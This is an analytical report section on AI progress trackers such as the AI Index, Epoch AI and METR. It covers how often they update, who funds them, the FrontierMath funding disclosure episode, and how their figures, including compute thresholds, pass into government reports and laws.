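With these checks, the AI Index's coding claim would be longer but more accurate: in February 2026, the best model solved 76.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when all models used the same agent program, and OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems.

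## How often trackers are updated, who pays, and which have stopped

An accurate figure can become misleading within months of a tracker publishing it. The 2026 AI Index came out on April 13. It counts notable models only up to the end of 2025, and its figures for papers and patents stop at 2024. If the next edition also appears in April, the latest count of papers will be more than 27 months old just before then.

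| Tracker | How soon new data appears | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, papers and patents | 15 months after the end of the year covered | One year |
| AI Index, models and investment | 3 months after the end of the year covered | One year, apart from corrections |
| State of AI Report | Probably within weeks | Usually one year |
| Epoch AI's model database | Two weeks for most major models, months for some others | A few days at most |
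| METR's chart | Between 0 and 11 weeks after a model's release, in the cases checked | About a month until May 2026, then at least five months |
| Our World in Data | 11 days after the 2026 AI Index; daily checks for some other sources | One year for most datasets |

METR's update log shows that its delay in adding new models varies widely. METR added OpenAI's o3 on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released it, but added Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after Google released it in November 2025.

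The State of AI Report is annual, but it moved from June in 2018 and 2019 to October in 2020, according to Benaich's list of past editions. The report therefore graded its 2019 predictions after 15 months instead of the intended twelve. Those predictions had the highest hit rate of any edition, but there were only six of them, so the extra time may not have contributed.

### What an annual report misses

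Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about seven times a year, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. An annual report that names the current leader can show at most one change between editions, so the three spring editions of the AI Index in that period could have shown at most two of the 17.

The delay before publication matters too. Stanford copied Epoch's list of models 60 days before it published the 2026 edition, longer than the typical leader holds first place.

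Still, readers may not lose much by missing most of these changes. Some of the leads were probably smaller than the error in the scores, and Epoch's estimates for old models shift as it adds data, which could change who led in a given month. A yearly figure is enough to show which country grants the most patents.

Performance figures can go out of date within months. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, would publish updates between its annual editions. The first edition had come out that January. By October, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

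### The work behind one METR result

Annual reports are late because they come out only once a year, while METR's results are late mainly because its measurements take so much work. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model. The computing alone would take a day, but repairs, restarts and manual checks extend the process to at least one to two weeks.

METR has to do some work before it first runs a model. If the model isn't public yet, METR has to set up access controls and learn how the developer's interface behaves. If the model is open-weight, METR has to find a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copies of the data, since otherwise the private tasks could leak.

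METR added at least 22 models between March 2025 and May 2026, according to its log. OpenAI alone released 20 notable models in 2025, so METR has to choose which to test. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and it also tests some models out of curiosity.

A new task suite adds work because the old models need new scores. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models. At 1,000 runs each, that would take about 14,000 runs, before testing anything new.

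Human time is the scarcest resource. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because METR's tasks have had about three successful attempts each, and some attempts fail. Three successful attempts on each of 20 such tasks would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of one person's full-time work, and cost at least $480,000.

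METR could probably raise that money, but finding the people is harder. Lee points out that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend four weeks on a test problem. They may also not want to work without AI. METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up developers' work was a randomized trial, which required them to do some of the work without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to join or withheld some of their tasks because they expected AI to make the work go faster. METR now considers that trial design unreliable.

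Each long task is valuable because there are so few. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

### Five months without a new point

From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added models to its chart about once a month, and the longest gap was 72 days. After it added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, the log shows no updates for about five months, until at least early October. An August copy of the page lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon.

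METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. A model's absence is therefore not evidence that it did badly, since METR may not have had time to test it, or may have tested it and not trusted the result. The second explanation is plausible for strong models, because METR had already warned that its test suite couldn't measure horizons above 16 hours and had called its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

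If horizons kept doubling every four months, the longest one would have grown 2.4-fold in those five months, while the chart gained no new points.

Copies of METR's chart stopped updating when the original did. The writer Dror Poleg publishes a version that shows the longest horizon so far, with updates expected monthly, but on September 1 its latest observation was still from April. Readers can't tell from such a line whether models have stopped improving or METR has stopped measuring them. Epoch AI's copy had no newer data either.

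Others filled the gap with estimates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that put the horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived that figure from Anthropic's internal capability index. It may be right, but it assumes that the old relationship between index scores and horizons still holds for models METR hasn't tested, and a new measurement would check that assumption.

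Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2's longer tasks in a post on November 20, and wrote in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Who pays Epoch AI

Continuous tracking needs a permanent staff, and at Epoch AI one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pays for much of that staff. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving's are by far the largest.

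| Date | Amount | Purpose, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

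An older version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists the grants up to 2024. These grants total about $47.8 million, and the last one makes up nearly half. The older page also lists smaller donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who gave $600,000 in January 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

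Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* describes the organization's tracking of models, hardware and supercomputers both as a public good, funded by revenue and donations, and as a paid service. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* included an appeal for $3 million.

There is little sign that Coefficient Giving's funding affects Epoch's numbers, although Coefficient Giving also funds a lot of work on the dangers of advanced AI and might like charts that show fast progress. Epoch has published findings that point the other way, such as its conclusion that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and outsiders can download the data and check it. Epoch's reliance on one funder for so much of its money is the more practical risk. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, the AI Index and Our World in Data could also lose their source of data on notable models.

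### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest over funding at any of these trackers involves FrontierMath. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and announced that it had solved just over 25% of the benchmark's problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's development, and that its contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the day of the presentation.

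Epoch got permission shortly before the announcement and added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper, but didn't mention that OpenAI also had access to many of the problems. That came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong. The contractor said that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them.

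Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had access to "much but not all" of the data. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. It also revealed that OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

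None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. However, a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose between techniques. Competitors couldn't do that, so OpenAI's score was not fully comparable with theirs, and readers had no way of knowing this in December 2024.

Withholding some problems from the sponsor is a sensible safeguard, because a model that benefited from access should do better on the problems its developer has seen than on the hidden ones. But the check is weak if the hidden set is small. If the set contains 50 problems and a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone would typically move the score by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so Epoch could detect a large advantage but not a modest one.

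Epoch's promise deals with the secrecy, which was the worst part of the episode, but it doesn't give developers equal access to the problems. Anyone comparing FrontierMath scores should still check whether one of the developers paid for the problems.

### Who pays the others

METR takes no money from the major AI companies. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR relies mainly on private philanthropy, including the Audacious Project, and accepts free computing credits from the companies in exchange for helping to test their models.

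The credits create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, since METR can't spend them on salaries. But METR needs 1,000 runs per model, so the credits are still valuable, and a company could withdraw them. Access matters more, and Mother Jones notes that it depends on each company's own policies while laws on independent audits are slowly being developed. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. This should help METR find out more, but it also gives METR more to lose if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Bank examiners have much stronger guarantees of independence.

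Stanford's AI Index has received support from companies it ranks. Past editions list Google and OpenAI as supporting partners, and those two companies have the largest number of notable models in the 2026 edition. Sponsorship is unlikely to explain that, since Epoch draws up the list of models and Stanford only counts them. It could more easily affect which subjects Stanford covers or how it words a finding, and readers can't test for that. Data suppliers such as Quid and McKinsey also benefit from being named in a report that journalists worldwide quote.

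Our World in Data lives on grants and donations from readers, and the State of AI Report on the investment firm behind it.

### Trackers that stopped or changed hands

Several trackers that researchers once relied on no longer exist in their original form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started one of the earliest, the AI Progress Measurement project, in 2017. It collected published results on problems such as image recognition and game playing in a public file that anyone could add to. The updates later stopped, probably in part because Peter Eckersley, who had led the project, left the foundation in 2018. The old charts are still useful as history, but a reader who doesn't notice the dates could mistake them for the current state of the field.

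Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The leaderboard ran the same tests on open-weight models and eventually covered more than 13,000 of them. By 2024 the original tests were nearly saturated, so Hugging Face replaced them with harder ones. The team later ended the leaderboard because it thought the tests no longer matched what new models were for, and that developers might keep optimizing for goals that had stopped mattering. The results remained available, but developers of small open models lost a free way to compare their models on the same tests.

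Papers with Code ended more abruptly. Facebook, now Meta, acquired the website in 2019 and closed it in July 2025 with little public explanation, redirecting visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers as a partial successor, and copies of the old data files survived. But the routine matching of new papers with their results, much of which volunteers had done, stopped.

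The closure removes one way for Epoch AI to find models it missed. Its weekly search now relies on Google's search service, supplemented by Epoch's staff, so Epoch still depends on a large AI company, though a different one.

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, has kept running by becoming a business. Researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as an academic project. In April 2025 they announced that they were forming a company, which raised $100 million a month later. The company has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks.

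The money makes Arena less likely to disappear the way Papers with Code did, which helps the AI Index and the State of AI Report because both use its ratings. But selling evaluations also gives Arena a financial reason to please the developers it rates, and credit rating agencies have the same conflict when they take fees from the companies they rate. The conflict isn't entirely new. Before Arena became a company, critics had already accused it of letting some developers test many private variants of a model.

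## How tracker charts enter laws, testimony and government reports

Legislators and officials usually see a tracker's figures secondhand, in an expert report, a lobbyist's submission or a news article. Whoever writes that document decides which figure to quote and how much of its definition to include.

### How the figures reach officials

Some tracker makers write directly for officials. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) is a short selection from the AI Index for policymakers. Under its first heading, on the public sector lagging behind industry in "frontier AI development", it reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. But a notable model doesn't have to be a frontier model. Stanford, as a university, would also benefit if governments spent more on computing for researchers.

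A figure gains authority when an expert panel cites it. The best-known report by such a panel is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in early 2026. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends the report as scientific evidence for policymaking. Its informal reviewers included Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, and Raymond Perrault, a longtime author of the AI Index. They are well placed to notice if the report misquotes their own data, though they may be slower than outsiders to question that data.

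In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern the most advanced models. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in June 2025.

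Companies and trade associations also pass figures on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, in its comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can also pay trackers for analysis, as Google DeepMind did when it commissioned *AI in 2030*, a study in which Epoch AI extended current trends in compute, electricity and data.

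News coverage reaches more officials but is harder to trace, because civil servants rarely cite a magazine article for a number they can find in an expert report. MeriTalk (2026), a publication about government technology, reported Stanford's 2.7% American lead over China along with its figure for private investment and a count of 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The American lead looks far smaller in the first figure than in the other two. METR's chart has been covered widely, including in MIT Technology Review and Mother Jones, and many officials have probably seen it there.

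Governments also employ their own researchers. The Congressional Research Service writes background papers for members of the US Congress. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests on AI models and has also reanalyzed METR's data.

### What changed on the way

The table compares six official statements with the tracker figures behind them.

| Official statement | The tracker's figure | The official wording | What changed |
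|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, key developments | METR: 80% horizon of about 25 minutes on self-contained software tasks | Agents can "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour | 80% success became "reliably" |
| The same report, outlook to 2030 | Epoch AI: compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year | Compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 | A trend became a forecast |
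| California report, capabilities | Probably Epoch AI: compute grows about fourfold a year | "Annual cost increases of approximately 4x" in compute | The source disappeared and "cost" appeared |
| California report, whistleblowers | AI Index 2024: counts of models by type of developer | Private companies build most foundation models | The numbers disappeared |
| Draghi's speech of September 2025 | Probably AI Index 2025: 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European notable models | 40, 15 and 3 "large foundation models" | "Notable" became "large foundation" |
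| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | METR: 80% horizons of individual models | A doubling time of 4.2 months | A new trend line |

The whistleblower passage is the safest of these uses because it doesn't depend on exact counts. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing laws protect government employees better than private-sector employees, which matters if companies build most of the models. No plausible correction to the AI Index's counts would show governments building most of them.

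### METR's chart in two official documents

The International AI Safety Report simplifies METR's result most in its opening list of developments, the part busy readers are most likely to see. The capabilities chapter gives both success rates, 50% on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes, and describes the tasks as well-specified software work. But it calls the people whose times METR used "human experts" without adding that they were new to each project.

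Using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the team projected that AI systems could complete software tasks several hours long by 2027 and several days long by 2030. The 2027 date already looks too late, because METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours in May 2026, although METR measured it on a newer version of the task suite.

That same month, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute published its own trend for METR's 80% horizons, with a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days. That is close to METR's own TH1.1 figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. The choice of years probably explains most of the difference between the institute's figure and the international one.

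The choice of doubling time matters for government planning. Starting from 25 minutes in August 2025, the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours, a full working week, in June 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in late 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months. Officials who read only one of the documents could misjudge how much time they have by a year and a half.

The UK AI Security Institute has used a third doubling time. The summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of its own tests, gives eight months for "performance in some areas". In cybersecurity, models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. A success rate of 50% can double only once more, so the eight months must refer to something else, probably the length of tasks. The doubling time is unclear when quoted without the data it describes.

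Bengio's team also reproduced a chart of Epoch's benchmark data from April 2023 to November 2025. The chart governments have predates the 2026 audits of two of its four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

### From Epoch's compute chart to a California law

The growth rate of training compute has passed through at least three documents. Bommasani and colleagues took the fourfold rate from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Rishi Bommasani also helped write that report, as did Tamay Besiroglu, who was then Epoch's associate director, and Anson Ho, the first author of the paper behind Epoch's capabilities index. The two reports aren't independent evidence for the rate, because one took it from the other and they share a writer.

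Calling the fourfold increase in compute a "cost" increase is a small error that overstates the growth in spending. Each operation gets cheaper as chips improve, so using four times as much compute costs less than four times as much money.

In the second edition, the rate is fivefold a year. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,100. In the same edition, the chapter's key points give 125-fold growth by 2030, while the text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold growth. The lower one may allow for a later start or for physical limits, but two civil servants who copy different figures into their briefings will differ by a factor of about 25.

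Bengio's team named Epoch under the chart of growth in computing power in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Inside Privacy's summary for corporate lawyers, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), attributes the information about that growth to "the Report" and does not mention Epoch.

California's legislators then used the state report to justify a law, *California SB 53* (2025). One of its findings cites the report and testimony from legislative hearings as reflecting advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks. The finding includes no growth rate or chart, so a measurement with an error range has become a general statement that AI is advancing, which is vaguer but also harder to get wrong.

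### Draghi's counts of AI models

Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), opens with Europe's slow growth, and AI is one example among many. Kroet (2024), in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi*, quoted the report's most widely repeated claim, that around 70% of "foundational AI models" since 2017 came from the United States. heise online's *Draghi competition report* gives more exact shares of 73% for the United States and 15% for China, which leaves 12% for all other countries, including Britain.

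Readers need to know which list of models such percentages are based on. In the 2024 AI Index alone, France was ahead of the United Kingdom on one list and far behind it on another. A phrase like "foundational AI models" doesn't identify the list Draghi used.

A year later, on September 16, 2025, Draghi gave a speech in Brussels on what had happened to his proposals. Briefly's *EU economy is falling behind rivals on growth, Draghi says* quotes his claim that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models "last year", China 15 and the EU three. The numbers and the year match Stanford's count of notable models, which don't have to be large or foundation models.

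The speech is also the most likely source for the journalists Batista Cabanas and Heinz, who repeated the three numbers four months later. Draghi had changed what the numbers counted, and the two journalists then left out the year.

According to Particle News' *Draghi Warns EU Is Falling Further Behind* (2025), Draghi used the same speech to call for a pause on the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. Stanford's count gives that proposal little support, because it covers models from 2024 and the first obligations under the EU's AI Act took effect only in February 2025. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but Europe was already far behind before the law existed. Expensive energy, which Draghi also mentioned, and scarce investment are at least as plausible explanations for the gap.

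### Compute thresholds

Training compute has a larger role in law than any other tracked quantity, because lawmakers made it a legal test. Developers have extra duties if they train a model using more than a set number of operations.

| Measure | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
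| California SB 1047 (2024) | $100 million in training cost | Safety duties for the developer | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk and requires evaluations and incident reports | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | A published safety framework | In force |

Bommasani and colleagues give several reasons lawmakers like this measure. There are fairly authoritative methods for calculating it. A developer can estimate it before training begins and prepare to comply, whereas test results are available only after training and the number of users only after release. Outsiders may be able to check it if they operate or monitor the data centers.

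As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars automatically rises in FLOP terms, while a threshold set in FLOP stays the same. At $2 per chip-hour, with the same chips as in the earlier cost example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rental price halved, it would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What Epoch's data contributed

Both thresholds are round powers of ten, so they look like rough filters rather than values read off a chart. Epoch contributed a long series of comparable estimates of training compute, though it didn't invent the idea of measuring it. Lawmakers and critics can use these estimates to see roughly which models a threshold would cover and how soon others would reach it.

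By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed exceeded the EU's threshold. The first was GPT-4, in 2023. Far fewer, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, exceed the American threshold. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to go from the European threshold to the American one. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest run when it is set would equal 1% of the largest run just under three years later.

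Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP soon becomes too low if lawmakers want to cover only the few most advanced models. If they want to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm, the number of models above the threshold doesn't matter, and the threshold may even be too high. Bengio's team cites an estimate that developers need two to six times less compute each year for the same performance. After two years, matching a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end of that range is below the European threshold too.

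A moving threshold, such as Epoch's definition of a frontier model as one of the ten largest at release, would avoid some of this but make a poor legal test. A company can't know whether its model will be in the top ten without knowing how much compute its competitors have used, and many keep that secret.

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. By that estimate, the American threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which replaced it. But Epoch's narrowest margin of error is a factor of three, so the true value could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. An outside estimate this uncertain can't settle whether GPT-5 exceeds the American threshold, which only OpenAI can determine from its own records.

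In practice, the law relies on developers to do this calculation. Bommasani and colleagues warn that self-assessment can fail, citing an earlier New York AI law under which regulated organizations decided whether they were covered and many didn't comply. Epoch's list could help a regulator choose which companies to question, but it shouldn't be used to conclude that a company isn't covered, because it lacks estimates for some of the most capable models.

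Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone. Models for images, text or biology need very different amounts, and compute doesn't measure how many people use a model. Developers also increasingly spend compute on running models, not only training them, and they train small models on the output of large ones. The report recommends compute as an easy first filter, followed by tests of risk or evidence of wide use. Experts don't agree on which tests to trust, though, and developers of open models often don't know who uses their models.

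The Institute for Law & AI largely agrees, but doesn't consider imprecision a decisive objection to compute thresholds. Most risks increase gradually, and governments still set cutoffs. Federal regulators, for example, apply stricter rules to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, although a bank with $249 billion is hardly safer. The institute expects compute thresholds to become obsolete and wants governments to be able to update them.

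The EU's law already allows for this, because regulators can also designate a model based on its size, test results or reach in the European market, for instance if at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it. A scientific panel can also alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. Epoch's counts are therefore a good reason to revise the threshold, but a weaker reason to abandon it.

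### One gap, opposite policies

Charts of the gap between countries are a less clear guide to policy than thresholds are. A speaker can cite the same gap to argue for faster development or for more restraint, depending on what they assume about the race.

| What the chart shows | Argument for going faster | Argument for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A small American lead | China could overtake the United States at any time | Racing hasn't produced a lasting lead, so an agreement would cost both sides little |
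| A large American lead | Other countries must catch up, and the United States should use its advantage | The United States has time to test its models properly |

Stanford's 2.7% fits the first row and its investment figures fit the second, so people can cite one report for all four arguments. None of these arguments follows from the chart alone. Arguing for speed also requires evidence that being ahead brings a lasting benefit and that safety rules would slow companies down. The case for restraint needs evidence that the danger is serious and that rivals would also hold back.

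Draghi and the California panel draw different conclusions about regulation from the same concern about competition. The Next Web (2024) reported Draghi's 70% figure as evidence that Europe fails to turn ideas into products, and a year later Draghi used similar figures while asking for fewer rules. Bommasani and colleagues also want the United States to stay competitive, but they see this as a reason for well-designed rules, arguing that safety failures could ruin the reputation of American AI abroad.

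The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* questions the idea of a contest between countries. Draghi treats American dominance in foundation models as a sign of European failure. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, sees this view as part of a European anxiety about competitiveness that goes back to the 1970s, when the rivals were Japan and the United States. Each time this anxiety resurfaced, the proposed remedy was more investment in high technology. A chart that ranks countries by their models can encourage Draghi's reading, because it shows who is ahead without measuring what the public gains.

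Journalists make the same kind of selection when they adapt a tracker for a national audience. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) picked five charts from that year's State of AI Report for European readers. One was a map of governments spending on "sovereign AI" to avoid depending on American or Chinese models. A European official could read it as a reason to spend more or as a warning that many countries are paying for the same thing.

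### Being cited and changing a decision

A citation shows that someone found a chart useful in an argument, but showing that the chart changed a decision requires evidence that the people responsible would otherwise have decided differently. Such evidence is rare, and most claims of influence come from the organizations that publish the trackers. Stanford HAI, for example, writes that government agencies around the world use the AI Index and that it has briefed companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo. These claims suggest that the index has an audience, but they don't show that it changed any decisions.

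SB 53 is the strongest evidence that an expert report influenced a law. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added duties to publish safety information in July 2025, a month after the California panel had recommended more transparency. But the bill had included protection for whistleblowers since February, before the panel published a draft, so the AI Index's count of private developers can't have been the reason for including it. The legislature also ignored some of the panel's advice by using annual revenue as a threshold, although Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics.

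The trackers probably had little influence on SB 53. The panel used their figures mostly as background and based its case for transparency on past experience with tobacco, energy and the internet. It would very likely have made the same recommendations if compute had grown threefold a year instead of fourfold.

The European Commission's president requested and backed Draghi's report, but it changed little in its first year. By September 2025, about 42 of its 383 recommendations (11%) had been fully implemented and another 20% partly, according to an independent count cited by Particle News. The count probably came from the Draghi Observatory. EPIC's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) describes how a Brussels think tank launched the Observatory that month to follow the reforms. Since AI was only one of the report's subjects, even full implementation wouldn't show that the figure for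 the share of AI models had persuaded anyone.

The timing of Europe's "AI factories" illustrates the problem. A reader of Draghi's figures might recommend these publicly funded supercomputing centers, where startups can develop large models, but the EU adopted the regulation for them in June 2024, three months before his report. Bruegel, an economic think tank, noted that the €7 billion supercomputing budget for 2021 to 2027 remained unchanged for the time being, but could grow substantially if governments listened to Draghi. Such an increase would have been better evidence of influence than citations.

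The AI Index has been available to officials in Washington since 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found no federal law that regulated AI broadly, only narrower provisions. Years of widely quoted charts had not produced agreement on what to do, though trackers may have shaped those provisions or helped opponents of regulation.

The clearest documented influence between a government and a tracker was by the government on the tracker, when South Korea's science ministry asked for a correction to the country's count and got it.
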